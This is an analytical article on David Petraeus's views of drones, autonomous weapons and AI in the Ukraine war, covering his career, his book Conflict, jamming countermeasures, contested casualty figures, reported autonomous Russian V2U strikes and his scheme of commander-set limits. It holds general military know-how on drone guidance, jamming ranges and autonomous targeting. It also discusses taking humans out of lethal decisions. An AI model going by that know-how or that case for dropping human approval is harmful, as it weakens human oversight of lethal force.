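# David Petraeus on drones, autonomy and AI in Ukraine and future warfare

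## Petraeus's career and the book Conflict

David Petraeus (born 1952) is a retired US Army general who commanded the American-led forces in Iraq and later in Afghanistan, and directed the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 2011 and 2012. He has travelled to Ukraine repeatedly since Russia's full-scale invasion of 2022, and now argues that the war there shows how armies will fight in future, with very large numbers of unmanned systems (air, ground or sea vehicles with nobody aboard) that increasingly run on their own software. He makes this argument most fully in *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay written with Isaac C. Flanagan, the co-founder of a non-profit that helps equip Ukrainian troops.

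Most drones (unmanned systems) are remotely piloted, meaning a person steers them throughout over a communications link, as operators in Nevada did with Predator aircraft over Afghanistan. For Petraeus and Flanagan, autonomy begins when the machine no longer needs that person, either because onboard software takes over after jamming cuts the link or because the mission never required a remote pilot. Autonomy is separate from the question of who decides on the use of force. A human *in* the loop must approve each use of force before it happens, while a human *on* the loop watches and can stop a machine that acts by itself. So a drone can fly itself to its target area and still need a person's permission to strike. Jamming matters so much in what follows because a drone that has lost its link has nobody in the loop or on it.

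### From West Point to the CIA

Petraeus graduated from West Point, the US Army's academy, in 1974, the year after the last American combat troops left Vietnam. At Princeton he finished a doctoral dissertation in 1987 on what the army had learned from that war and how the lessons shaped officers' influence over later decisions to use force. Vietnam is also the first warning in his 2026 essay with Flanagan. They write that the United States spent years on large search-and-destroy operations and turned to protecting the population only in late 1968, when it had already lost public support at home.

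Petraeus led the 101st Airborne Division in the invasion of Iraq in 2003. At the last commanders' meeting before the invasion, he asked what would happen after the regime fell and was told, as Elliot Ackerman recounts in the New Statesman, "You just get us to Baghdad, Dave". He returned to Iraq to build up its security forces, ran the army's centre for doctrine and officer education at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas from late 2005, and commanded all coalition forces in Iraq from February 2007 to September 2008. He then led Central Command, which covers the Middle East and Central Asia, before spending a year in command in Afghanistan. He left the army in August 2011 and became CIA director a week later. He resigned in November 2012 over an extramarital affair with his biographer, Paula Broadwell. In 2015 he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour charge of mishandling classified information, which he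 had given to Broadwell. A court sentenced him to two years' probation and fined him $100,000.

### The four tasks and the 2006 manual

Petraeus later drew on two things from his Leavenworth posting in the drone debate. One was a new manual on counterinsurgency, the fight against rebels who live among a population. He oversaw it with James Amos, a Marine Corps general. Academics, human rights advocates and journalists helped officers write it, which was unusual for an army publication. The army and the Marines published the manual in 2006, ten months after drafting began. Revising core doctrine (a military's official written guidance on how its forces fight) normally takes at least fifteen months, and Petraeus and Flanagan cite the manual as the exception.

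The other was a theory of what a top leader should do. In Jackson School Journal's *A Conversation with General David H. Petraeus on Strategic Military Leadership* (2024), he dates it to his time at Leavenworth, between his second and third tours in Iraq, and divides the job into four tasks. The leader must get the big ideas right, communicate them to everyone with a stake in the outcome, oversee their execution, and then work out how to refine them and repeat the cycle. Petraeus says getting the big ideas right, by which he means choosing the right strategy, is "far and away" the most important task, and he considers a leader's other qualities irrelevant without the judgment to do it.

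Petraeus's main example is Iraq in 2007. President George W. Bush sent nearly 30,000 extra troops in what became known as the "surge", but Petraeus says the change in approach mattered most. American units had previously cleared districts of insurgents and then left. Now they stayed and lived among the residents, behind walls and checkpoints where guards checked biometric identity cards. Petraeus and Flanagan say violence fell by nearly 90 percent within eighteen months.

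The case is hard to interpret because the new idea arrived together with more troops and with local militias, the "Sons of Iraq", whom the Americans persuaded to guard their own communities. Ard (2024), in a review of *Conflict* for the CIA's own journal, notes that a theory can look much smarter with more battalions behind it. Ard also wishes Petraeus had asked whether the eventual outcomes in Iraq and Afghanistan point to a flaw in counterinsurgency theory itself. Petraeus mostly blames wavering commitment in Washington and poor partners in Baghdad and Kabul. He may be right, but his explanation is hard to test, because any failure can be blamed on the people who stopped supporting the theory, while successes still count in its favor.

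The drone argument has the same difficulty, because it applies the first of the four tasks to new equipment. Petraeus and Flanagan write that the technology is on its way, but "the big ideas, the concepts, must arrive first".

### Experience with armed drones

The United States learned to use armed drones during the wars in which Petraeus served. According to the 2026 essay, the American military had 90 unmanned aircraft in 2001 and nearly 11,000 by 2015. In the spring of 2008, troops under his command used armed Predators to hunt rocket crews in Sadr City, a district of Baghdad. At the CIA he took over a campaign of drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, and within his first month one strike killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen who recruited for al-Qaeda. People piloted these aircraft remotely and decided on the strikes.

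Two limits on such weapons appear in his later writing, one of manpower and one political. James Bradshaw notes in MercatorNet's *How warfare has evolved* that Petraeus and his co-author Andrew Roberts point out how many people an "unmanned" aircraft needs at bases elsewhere. This observation comes from the Predator era. It applies much less to a small drone with a single pilot, and less still to a machine that needs no pilot. On the political limit, Petraeus and Flanagan write that no algorithm can judge whether a strike would serve the strategy or "create more enemies than it takes off the battlefield". This is a counterinsurgency commander's reasoning, and it seems to fit the CIA's campaign as well as any, though Petraeus does not tie it to that campaign in particular.

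For a long time, Petraeus treated drones as only one of several important technological changes. In *As machines wage war, human nature endures*, Petraeus (2017) listed unmanned aircraft, ships and ground vehicles among the products of the information revolution, but gave as much credit to the less visible ability to combine intelligence from every source and locate friendly and enemy forces.

### Conflict

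In *Conflict*, Petraeus and Roberts (2023) trace warfare from 1945 to Ukraine in ten chapters, the last two on the Ukraine war and "The Wars of the Future". Roberts is a British historian best known for his biographies of Churchill and Napoleon. He and Petraeus cover only the wars they think changed how people fight, including Britain's little-remembered campaign in Borneo as well as Korea and Vietnam.

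The four tasks unify the book. Mao Zedong performed them and won China against a much larger army. General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, misread the kind of war he was fighting and failed at the first task. The book gives technology less weight. Ard reports the authors' view that superior equipment often does not decide a war and that training and morale are still decisive, and quotes their line that "Man still stands at the center of the picture". The authors also argue that war can go backwards, as it did when Iran and Iraq returned to trenches and poison gas in the 1980s.

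Readers now look to the book for Petraeus's early views on AI, so it matters which chapters he wrote. Martin Di Caro, reviewing it for The Washington Times (2023), credits him with the three chapters on Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. Ard calls Roberts the lead author and credits Petraeus with the same three subjects. Neither reviewer credits him with the chapters on Ukraine and future war. Petraeus and Roberts both put their names to the book, so it is fair to hold Petraeus to the views in those chapters, but it would be rash to treat any one sentence in them as his wording.

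The Ukraine chapter is largely a study in leadership. It presents Volodymyr Zelensky as a "truly Churchillian leader" who performs all four tasks superbly, and Vladimir Putin as the reverse. *Conflict* describes the war as the first "open-source war" and, by Ard's account, is enthusiastic about the Ukrainians' embrace of new technology. Its view of drones seems fairly conventional. In Van Staden's summary for the Australian Army's *Land Power Library*, unmanned aircraft let a state scout and strike with precision without risking its own soldiers, which is about as true of the Predator as of the drones used in Ukraine.

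*Conflict* goes further on AI, which it describes, in van Staden's paraphrase, as inevitable and transformative, with uses ranging from predicting supply needs to fully autonomous weapons. It expects leadership in AI to help determine which states hold power, and governments to put that race ahead of ethical restraint. It also warns of catastrophic miscalculation if autonomous systems operate without human oversight, and of the moral compromises involved in fielding them at all. Van Staden summarises loosely, dividing the book into four parts that do not appear in the contents list, so the balance between promise and warning may partly be the reviewer's. The references place the whole discussion of AI on pages 412 to 419, eight pages out of roughly 440.

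Bradshaw's review pairs this material with the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's leading nuclear scientist, on a country road in November 2020. A robotic machine gun with a camera and facial recognition software stood in a parked pickup truck. It found its target within seconds and fired, and the truck then blew up. Recognising a face and deciding to shoot are different steps, and MercatorNet's version does not make clear whether a person or the software decided to shoot, though the story is often told as an example of autonomous killing. A person clearly still controls the firing of the remote-controlled machine guns in Ukraine that Bradshaw goes on to mention.

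By October 2024, Petraeus had shifted his emphasis to autonomous systems. He told the Jackson School Journal that systems "not remotely piloted but algorithmically piloted" were becoming more prominent, and that keeping humans in the loop would put a force at a major disadvantage in many operations.

### How reviewers received it

Most reviewers liked the book, and several thought the Ukraine chapter its best. In *Book Review*, for the national security site The Cipher Brief, Griffin found the chapter the most compelling support for the book's thesis and approved of the authors' refusal to predict the war's outcome. The reviewer for the New York Journal of Books saw "serious insights" in the last two chapters but complained that the authors had skipped Israel's 2006 war with Hezbollah, in which a non-state force fought with missiles and military organisation. Brendan Simms noted that the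 jacket shows a Kalashnikov rifle above a drone, and judged in *The Kalashnikov & the Drone* that drones are now as central to modern war as the rifle.

Some of the most favorable reviews came from people close to Petraeus. In a 2024 review for the US Army War College, John Nagl, who had worked on the 2006 manual, called the book the closest thing to a Petraeus memoir. Michael O'Hanlon called it excellent in The Cipher Brief's *Conflict is One Part History, One Part Petraeus Memoir*. He had been in Ukraine with Petraeus that September.

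Reviewers of the closing chapters mostly complained about omissions. Ard found little on how modern navies might fight, an awkward gap given the possibility of war over Taiwan, and an unwillingness to contemplate the worst that nuclear weapons could do. Ard also noted that the authors want generous spending on air power and have no second thoughts about the F-35, a very expensive crewed fighter. Ackerman, who reviewed the book alongside another in the New Statesman, accepted the case for deterrence but finished both wanting "a more elevated solution" than endless preparation for war. Bradshaw, in MercatorNet, challenged the thesis more directly. Petraeus contrasts Zelensky, who stayed, with the Afghan president who fled in 2021, but Bradshaw argued that people who share no common loyalty will not hold out, whoever leads them and whatever weapons they have.

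Hardly any reviewers examined the book's pages on AI. Griffin mentions AI in half a sentence, alongside sensors and cyber operations, and adds that the book's main lessons about future war rest on history rather than new technology. The good reviews are therefore evidence about the book's history and its account of leadership, but provide almost none about whether its forecasts for autonomous weapons are sound.

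An updated edition, subtitled *The Evolution of Warfare from 1945 to Gaza*, adds material on the war between Israel and Hamas, which began days before the first edition went on sale. Petraeus and Roberts added no separate chapter for it, so the book still has ten chapters, and it still ends with Ukraine and the wars of the future.

### Business interests and Isaac Flanagan

Petraeus also works in finance. The Jackson School Journal identified him in 2024 as chairman of the KKR Global Institute, part of the investment firm KKR. The author's note to his 2017 article also lists the institute and a seat on the board of Optiv, a cybersecurity company. Neither post by itself ties him to a maker of drones or military software, but his senior position at a large investor is relevant because he urges governments to spend heavily on new defence technology.

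Flanagan has a different kind of stake. He has lived in Kyiv since May 2022 and, according to his author page at Defense One, co-founded Zero Line, an American non-profit that finds international donors to meet pressing needs in Ukraine. Zero Line named him as the contact for a plan to raise $10 million to provide all 300 squads of one Ukrainian brigade with consumer drones, Starlink satellite terminals, optics, software and training. It hoped that American government money would follow once the scheme had been shown to work. Flanagan openly sides with Ukraine. At a discussion of Petraeus's reflections in April 2026, he said that the West must be ready to join the struggle directly, according to the organisers' report, Kyiv Security Forum's *Ukraine must prevail in this struggle between good and evil* (2026).

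## How Petraeus says drones have changed the war in Ukraine

Petraeus sees the "real genius" in how the Ukrainians combine surveillance, targeting and strikes into one system, more than in the drones themselves. He said this in Kyiv in April 2026, in an interview for CBS News' *Ex-CIA director David Petraeus says U.S. needs to learn "whole new concept"*.

### From sighting to strike

The sequence begins with surveillance drones, which watch the ground around the front almost without a break. Their sightings go onto Delta, Ukraine's battle management platform. An engineer who knows the technology described Delta to CBS News as a sort of "military Google maps", a digital map of positions and targets. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, writes in the center's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous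 Warfare* (2025) that Ukraine's military increasingly requires all unmanned and reconnaissance systems to send data to shared maps like this. Foreign suppliers have to comply too, and the American company Skydio has linked its drones to Delta.

Drones then take turns keeping a target in view. Petraeus described watching surveillance drones follow a single Russian soldier this way until attack drones arrived. He said anyone seen in the open must get into a deeply buried position very quickly or "it's not going to end well". By his estimate, this danger extends roughly 20 miles (32 kilometres) from the front. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, describes a Ukrainian plan for a 15-kilometre "kill zone" that might later extend to 40. Petraeus's figure falls between the two, so either the zone had grown by the spring of 2026 or he meant its outer reach, where coverage is presumably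 thinner.

Oliynyk (2026) reports in *Ukrainian drones have struck over 800,000 Russian assets in 2026 so far* that a crew earns points after a confirmed strike and can exchange them for more drones, ground robots or jammers on a state-run market called Brave1. Petraeus calls this the "gamification of war" and approves of it as an incentive.

Heavy equipment is vulnerable in such a zone. Tanks and artillery "increasingly operate only under extraordinary threat", Petraeus told the House of Lords on 1 September 2026, in a lecture quoted by UK Defence Journal. According to the summary of RUSI's *Episode 128*, a podcast he recorded for the London defence institute where he is senior vice-president, traditional armoured manoeuvre has effectively stopped. In autumn 2024 Petraeus also told The Cipher Brief that air defences kept both sides' planes away from the front line and that drones now provided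 the close air support. He thought armies should count drones as munitions, to be used up like shells.

Drones have disrupted supply and evacuation the most. A truck driver is as visible to them as a tank crew, so remotely driven vehicles increasingly carry ammunition, food and water forward and sometimes bring the wounded back. In *Race to build drone swarms could decide Ukraine, says Petraeus* (Hauschild, 2026), Petraeus said that a wounded soldier in Afghanistan could reach a hospital in 45 minutes, whereas in Ukraine "the challenge is just getting them out". The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian drone innovations are likely achieving effects battlefield air interdiction* cites a Ukrainian serviceman who said in July 2025 that Russian forces were hitting two or three vehicles a day on one highway near Pokrovsk, and that troops had to bring supplies up on foot.

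Petraeus also thinks constant surveillance has nearly ended surprise. In September 2025 he told MacAlpine, in *"Software-Defined Warfare" Has Arrived*, that the last real surprise on this battlefield was Ukraine's 2024 incursion into the Russian region of Kursk. Kursk is an awkward example, though, because drones were already watching both armies and a large Ukrainian force still caught the Russians unprepared. By Petraeus's account, Ukraine had assembled elements of four mechanised brigades, with artillery, air defence and engineers, and seized about 1,000 square kilometres. Perhaps surveillance is densest where armies expect to fight. If so, a commander could still surprise the enemy by attacking in a quiet sector, or at least could in 2024.

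Surprise was clearly still possible far behind the front. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine launched drones from the roofs of trucks it had smuggled close to Russian airfields. Petraeus says a few million dollars' worth of drones took out strategic aircraft worth $5 billion to $7 billion. Kirichenko puts the damage at $7 billion and 34 percent of Russia's long-range bombers, and cites the raid as an example of imagination and low-tech methods undermining a stronger opponent. Petraeus says Ukraine also sank a third of Russia's Black Sea Fleet with almost no navy. Aerial drones found the ships, and unmanned boats steered remotely by people sank them. The remaining ships withdrew to the eastern Black Sea, which reopened the western half to Ukrainian grain exports.

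### The assault near Kharkiv

In December 2024 Ukraine's 13th National Guard brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, without sending soldiers forward in the initial assault. Petraeus and Flanagan treat the attack as the high point of remote control. Remote-controlled ground vehicles advanced to clear and lay mines and to fire on the Russian defences. Surveillance drones showed the pilots the battlefield, while bomber drones and first-person-view (FPV) drones attacked from above. FPV drones are small and cheap, and pilots fly them by camera feed, often to crash them into targets. CSIS says the brigade used dozens of ground vehicles and FPV drones, and that the surviving ground vehicles returned behind Ukrainian lines. Infantry then took the ground, which they still held in March 2026.

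Humans steered all of these machines. The pilots sat in separate places, watched shared video feeds and timed their moves by hand, and the machines did not communicate with each other. Petraeus and Flanagan say this, but they also say that Russian jamming did not bring down a single "autonomous system", although the assault involved none by their own definition. The brigade had taken its soldiers out of the most dangerous part of an attack, but it had not reduced the number of people needed to run the attack and may well have increased it.

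In April 2026, President Zelensky announced that unmanned systems alone had captured a Russian position whose defenders surrendered. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* also reports his claim that ground robots had completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of the year, but cautions that "unmanned" still did not mean "autonomous". If Zelensky's account is right, machines had taken over the step that infantry performed at Lyptsi, at least for long enough to accept a surrender, though holding a position for months is harder.

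### Jamming, cable and software

Unlike the crews at Lyptsi, many others lose their radio links. A jammer drowns out a drone's control or satellite navigation signal by broadcasting powerful radio energy on the same frequency. CSIS reports that Russian units use two kinds of jammer. Portable ones protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses the drone during its final approach. Larger sets with big generators disrupt much wider areas. Ukraine's jammers often interfere with its own drones, and hills or buildings can also block the signal. Operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time.

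One remedy is to send the drone's commands through a fibre-optic cable that it unspools behind it, which leaves no radio link to jam. Petraeus points out that the cable limits the drone's range and is itself in limited supply. Bondar notes in her later study of Russia, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), that the cable's weight also reduces the drone's explosive load and flying time.

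The other remedy is software that flies the last stretch. The pilot steers the drone towards the target by radio and confirms the target on a video screen. An onboard computer then locks on and guides the drone in, even if the radio link fails. CSIS found that target recognition ranges had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, so a drone can lock on well before it enters a jammer's 300-metre range and no longer needs its pilot once inside. One Ukrainian kit, ZIR, has a computer and camera about the size of a bar of soap and can engage vehicles moving at up to 64 kilometres an hour.

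CSIS reports that such guidance raises the success rate from around 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, and that one or two drones can then do what previously took eight or nine. Kirichenko reports a rise from 30–50 percent to about 80 percent. The starting figures probably differ because Kirichenko's matches the one CSIS gives for highly skilled pilots. These estimates are rough because they come from a war and CSIS relied heavily on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, but the guidance does seem to raise the success rate.

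Petraeus expects the next generation to be "algorithmically piloted drones that you can't jam". These drones would have no control link to jam, but decoys, camouflage, fog and snow can still confuse recognition software, and Ukrainian engineers have to keep retraining their software on fresh footage.

Petraeus and Flanagan counted drones with AI-assisted targeting in the thousands, among millions of remotely controlled ones. Russia may have spread a simpler version of the technology more widely. Every mass-produced variant of its Molniya, a foam and plywood aircraft that initially cost about $300, carries basic homing software. The software follows a moving, high-contrast shape that an operator has already chosen, but it cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor. Russia launched about 2,200 of one Molniya model in September 2025.

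### Casualties, output and updates

Petraeus's figures have shifted during 2026, most strikingly on casualties. RUSI's summary of his September podcast attributes nearly 90 percent of Russia's killed and wounded at the front to unmanned systems, while in the Lords he said only "the overwhelming majority". The closest official match is a statement of 22 June 2026 by Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister. In Oliynyk's translation, drones account for "over 90% of enemy losses". Glavnoe's *Fedorov* (2026) translates the same statement as 90 percent of *strikes*, which is a different claim because a strike may destroy an empty truck without causing casualties.

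Other estimates are lower. In October 2025, Kirichenko attributed 70–80 percent of battlefield casualties to drones. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, quoted in Odessa Journal's *Oleksandr Syrskyi*, attributes about 60 percent of all "fire damage" along the front to drones and 40 percent to artillery. Kyiv Post's *Syrsky* gives the lowest range, saying that most Ukrainian army estimates hold drones directly responsible for a quarter to a half of Russian casualties and equipment losses.

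Fedorov's statement about drone strikes gave a figure of 31,530 Russians killed or seriously wounded in May 2026. That is 70 percent of the monthly total from all causes that Hauschild cites for September, an estimate of about 45,000. The months differ and the definitions may too, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it fits Kirichenko's range better than it fits 90 percent. Drones may also be credited with too large a share of casualties, because their cameras record the hits. Kabachynskyi writes in *Ukraine's drone strikes hit up to 100,000 Russian troops in late 2025* that Ukraine verifies each drone casualty before counting it and rewards the crew. A mine or a shell often leaves no footage. Drones probably now cause most Russian casualties, but the 90 percent figure is best treated as a Ukrainian government claim that Petraeus has adopted.

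Petraeus and Flanagan wrote in March 2026 that Ukraine had assembled 3.5 million drones in 2025 and might reach seven million in 2026. By September, RUSI's summary gave a figure of about eight million a year. CSIS puts the 2024 total at nearly two million, so the claimed output has roughly doubled each year. Petraeus and Flanagan put US production at 300,000 to 400,000 drones a year, about a tenth of Ukraine's 2025 total, while CBS News puts it at roughly 300,000.

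Petraeus and Flanagan estimate that 200,000 remotely controlled drones take off each month in Ukraine, or 2.4 million a year, which allows a partial check of these totals. That rate fits an output of 3.5 million, after subtracting drones that are used for training, kept as spares or defective. It would fit eight million only if launches have multiplied or large stocks are building up, so the newest figure may describe production capacity as much as drones delivered to the front.

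His figures for how often software is updated also differ. The essay says every two weeks. A month later, in Ma (2026), *Ukraine will have the most important defense industrial base in the free world*, he said less than a week, and RUSI's summary says weekly. All three say hardware changes every few weeks. Practice presumably varies between units and manufacturers, and he offers no measurement for any of the figures. The difference matters little to his argument, because even two weeks is far shorter than the multiyear cycles of American procurement.

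### Has full autonomy already arrived?

Petraeus told CBS News in April 2026 that fully autonomous systems, in which humans define the mission and machines execute it, would be possible "within a couple of years". In September he told the Lords to expect them in the "months and years ahead". Systems that meet his definition may already have existed before he made the forecast.

In March 2025 CSIS concluded that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield". Thirteen months later it judged that Russia had likely fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 still carried modems for the mobile phone network. Those from October and November had cameras, a laser altimeter and an Nvidia computer running image-recognition software, but no means of communication. Since nobody could contact these drones in flight, the software must have been choosing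 the targets.

CSIS also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. The drones still had modems at the time, so an operator could have intervened, which weakens the incident as evidence of autonomy.

The best-documented deaths came on 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza (2026) summarised a New York Times investigation of the attack. The drone was one of about six flying together, none of which transmitted radio signals. Ukrainian investigators said they found terrain images for navigation in its unencrypted computer, and code that showed what kinds of target it had been trained to recognise. An operator had apparently sent it to the petrol station and left it to pick the exact target, such as a propane tank. According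 to The Insider, it failed to steer around a nearby building and exploded short of its target.

The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in publicising Russian killings of civilians. But reporters saw and photographed the computers in two similar drones, and the missing antennas match what CSIS had described months earlier. Ukraine says Russia has tested such drones in the city since May. Fedorov said Ukraine was itself testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently.

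An earlier case is much less certain. In June 2026 several outlets reported that ten Ukrainian drones in "Terminator mode" had killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a 2024 test. The story comes from New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), which cites a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) names him as Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone manufacturer, and puts the death toll at two soldiers. He thinks Ukraine should relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting and is building his own autonomous system. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Hauschild's later article describes the killings as "revealed", with an unknown number of dead, but adds no second witness. The test may well have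 happened, but so far Kokhanovskyy's account is the only evidence for it.

All of these cases involve small numbers of drones with cheap, fairly crude technology. Petraeus and Flanagan describe a more ambitious "autonomy from launch", in which machines coordinate within a formation and adapt to changing conditions inside limits a commander has set. They acknowledge that it exists "only in fledgling form", and the Zaporizhzhia wreckage is consistent with that.

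### Swarms

A swarm is a large group of drones that coordinate their attack. In September 2026 Petraeus told Hauschild that there was at present "no defence" against swarms. He was more careful in the Lords, where he said full autonomy would make possible "swarms for which we presently possess no adequate defense". He argues that a shortage of pilots now limits how many drones can fly at once, because each one needs a person with a joystick for 30 to 60 minutes. Defenders can currently bring down 90 percent of drones, he told Hauschild, but software would remove that limit on numbers.

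If defenders stop nine drones in ten, the figure Petraeus gives, ten get through out of a hundred and a hundred out of a thousand. The defence would probably do worse against a thousand at once, because it would run out of interceptors or time. This argument depends only on mass and autonomy, so it would hold even if the drones did not coordinate. Coordination would make the attack more efficient, but it is the part that engineers have not solved.

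In 2025 CSIS found that swarming was at the stage of "small-scale experiments". That September, Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how to* (2025) reported that Ukraine had used small AI-run groups in combat. Groups of six or seven V2Us seem to recognise each other by markings on their wings and to regroup after losses, but CSIS says this is inferred from footage. The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no sign that any had reached the front. A Ukrainian defence source told Hauschild that large AI-enabled swarms were not currently achievable.

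Petraeus is forecasting the effect of a weapon that nobody yet has at scale, against defences that will also change before it arrives. Kokhanovskyy's new project, for instance, is a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors. The warning is a reasonable argument for starting to prepare, but nobody can know that there will be "no defence".

### What drones have not replaced

Some of the evidence suggests a smaller change than Petraeus describes. Ukraine's commander-in-chief estimates that artillery still does 40 percent of the damage. CSIS describes small drones wearing down the defences around important targets so that artillery can make the decisive strike. Ukraine also relies on drones partly because other weapons were scarce. Kyiv Post traces this reliance to late 2023, when American deliveries of conventional weapons such as artillery and tanks stopped.

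Others doubt that machines can operate without people or stay ahead of countermeasures. Michael Kofman, an analyst of the Russian military whom Kirichenko cites, asks what happens when autonomous systems break down, since somebody has to repair and redeploy them. Treston Wheat, a risk analyst, notes that al-Qaeda responded to American electronic surveillance by using paper messages and couriers. These are good reasons to expect limits, but not to conclude that the limits are close.

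In 2024 Petraeus told The Cipher Brief that Ukraine's new conscription law was "maybe the most significant development" of recent months, because Russia had at least a four-to-one advantage in manpower. By 2026 he was emphasizing technology more. He told CBS News that unmanned systems had offset Russia's advantages and that Ukraine had made greater "incremental gains" than Russia over the previous two months.

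Petraeus answered doubters in the Lords mainly by addressing their motives. He expected "fierce resistance from advocates of existing force structures and legacy systems". That is probably true of some of them, but it does not answer the objection that infantry had to take the ground at Lyptsi. The incremental gains are better evidence, and suggest that drones can help an outnumbered army stop a larger one and push it back a little. Petraeus and Flanagan expect autonomous formations to restore large-scale attack, but that is much less clear on a front where armour can hardly move.

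## Which decisions Petraeus would leave to machines

Petraeus would let machines carry out most of an attack, including the strike itself, inside limits that a commander sets beforehand. People would keep decisions about escalation, dealings with the local population, and whether a strike helps or harms the political aim. Petraeus and Flanagan call deciding what to leave to machines the "command-design problem". They expect the side that solves it best to win, even against an enemy with more drones.

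### How his view changed between 2017 and 2026

In his 2017 article, Petraeus recalled that as a serving officer he disliked the late-1990s term "network-centric warfare". He preferred "network-enabled, leadership-centric warfare", because leaders still choose the strategy and make the key decisions. He also expected human beings to keep setting the "parameters" within which autonomous weapons act. He worried that invention tends to advance faster than ethics, as it did when the European powers built mass industrial armies before the First World War without foreseeing the slaughter. He thought future security would depend more on "concepts of restraint" than on technical breakthroughs.

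He sounded more alarmed in 2019. In an interview quoted in Axios' *Automated war*, he said "we might be doomed by technological advances" if people let technology "start making big decisions on its own". He doesn't specify in the quoted remark which decisions he considers big.

In his October 2024 interview with the Jackson School Journal, Petraeus called keeping humans in the loop "a major disadvantage" in many operations because of the speed of future warfare. He acknowledged "operational and ethical concerns" but gave them only one sentence. A year later MacAlpine asked whether the prospect frightened him. "Of course it does", he answered, but he added that a CIA director learns to deal with the world as it is. He called worries about a machine using force with nobody in the loop "very legitimate". The 2026 essay makes the claim about speed without the earlier qualifications: "the side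 that waits for human approval before acting will lose".

Petraeus's position has changed less than it appears to. In both 2017 and 2026, he has people set the limits and machines act within them, and his 2019 warning is consistent with this if "big decisions" means escalation and politics. He has changed his mind about how often a person must approve individual strikes, or at least he now says openly that waiting for approval is dangerous. He also uses the word "concepts" differently. In 2017 he wanted concepts for restraint, while he and Flanagan now ask for concepts for fighting and propose no limits that rival states might agree on. Judging by his answer to MacAlpine, this may be because he thinks these weapons are coming whatever anyone feels about them. But that is a prediction about what governments will choose, and he has some influence over their choice.

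### What the commander decides beforehand

In Petraeus and Flanagan's scheme, machines that lose their remote-control link would choose among actions the commander has authorised. They distinguish "autonomy from launch" from the autonomy of a cruise missile, which follows a set path to a fixed place. Commanders would eventually mass the machines into formations of air, ground and sea systems. The scheme would save time because staff officers would no longer have to brief options, wait for a decision and pass orders to pilots while the opportunity disappears.

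All of that deliberation has to happen earlier instead. Before launch, the commander must put the following into terms precise enough for a machine to execute:

- the intent, including what success would look like
- which actions the machines may take and which they may not
- the types of target, the area and the time limit
- the conditions that must hold before they use force, or a non-kinetic means of attack
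- when to abort
- what to do if the link fails, or if they meet something the commander did not anticipate

After launch, people watch the mission and can redirect or abort it, but this human-on-the-loop control lasts only as long as the communications link works.

Petraeus and Flanagan compare this to how commanders delegate to trusted subordinates, but they concede that software needs far more explicit instructions. The last item on the list looks like the hardest to get right. A lieutenant who meets something the order did not cover can consider what the commander would have wanted. Software can only follow a default the commander has set, such as "stop" or "return", and it must first detect that the situation is new.

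People would still decide whether to escalate, how to treat the local population, and whether a strike "serves or undermines political objectives". Petraeus and Flanagan want these decisions to stay "irreducibly human" in every type of conflict, above all in democracies. Commanders would remain accountable for what the machines do.

In October 2026, Petraeus forecast "the beginning of autonomous systems of autonomous systems" in four years, according to TechSpot's *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030* (2026). Software would presumably assign work to other software. Bondar and Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) that the decision to kill will really be made in this coordinating layer, which combines sensor feeds and assigns targets. They want the Pentagon to regulate it as a weapon in its own right. A commander could still set the limits,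 but they would apply to a whole chain of programs whose combined behavior is harder to foresee.

### The 500-metre rule

In the one worked example Petraeus and Flanagan give, a commander might authorise machines to strike enemy armoured vehicles moving within a defined corridor, but require human confirmation before they engage any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school.

Their example is a favourable one, because civilians seldom drive armoured vehicles and a computer can easily measure a distance. But the drone has to know where the schools are and its own position, perhaps while the enemy is jamming satellite navigation. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their data, reportedly out of date, still listed as a military facility, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A 500-metre rule that relied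 on the same data would not have protected that school.

Petraeus and Flanagan do not discuss what a drone should do if a jammer cuts its link just as a tank comes within 500 metres of a school, so any answer is an inference from their other rules. A disconnected machine may choose only among authorised actions, and a strike near a school is not authorised until a person confirms it, so the drone should hold its fire. It could circle until the link returns, look for another target in the corridor, or abort, and the commander would have had to pick one of these before launch.

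If the machines hold fire until a human replies, an enemy who works out the rule can park beside a school, switch on a jammer and be safe from them. The commander could instead let them strike if no reply comes within a certain number of seconds, but then human confirmation would protect the school only when the enemy chose not to jam. So the rule works only if the commander is willing to wait for approval and sometimes lose the target. That seems acceptable, because letting one tank escape does not lose a war. But it means that "the side that waits will lose" cannot be true of every decision, even in the scheme that Petraeus and Flanagan propose.

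### Does the missile-defence comparison hold?

In 2024 Petraeus supported his claim about speed by pointing to missile defence, where machines must "hit a bullet with a bullet". He said the machine in such systems carries out the engagement "once the human clears it to do so". Taken literally, this means a human still approves the engagement, so missile defence is an odd example to support removing humans from the loop.

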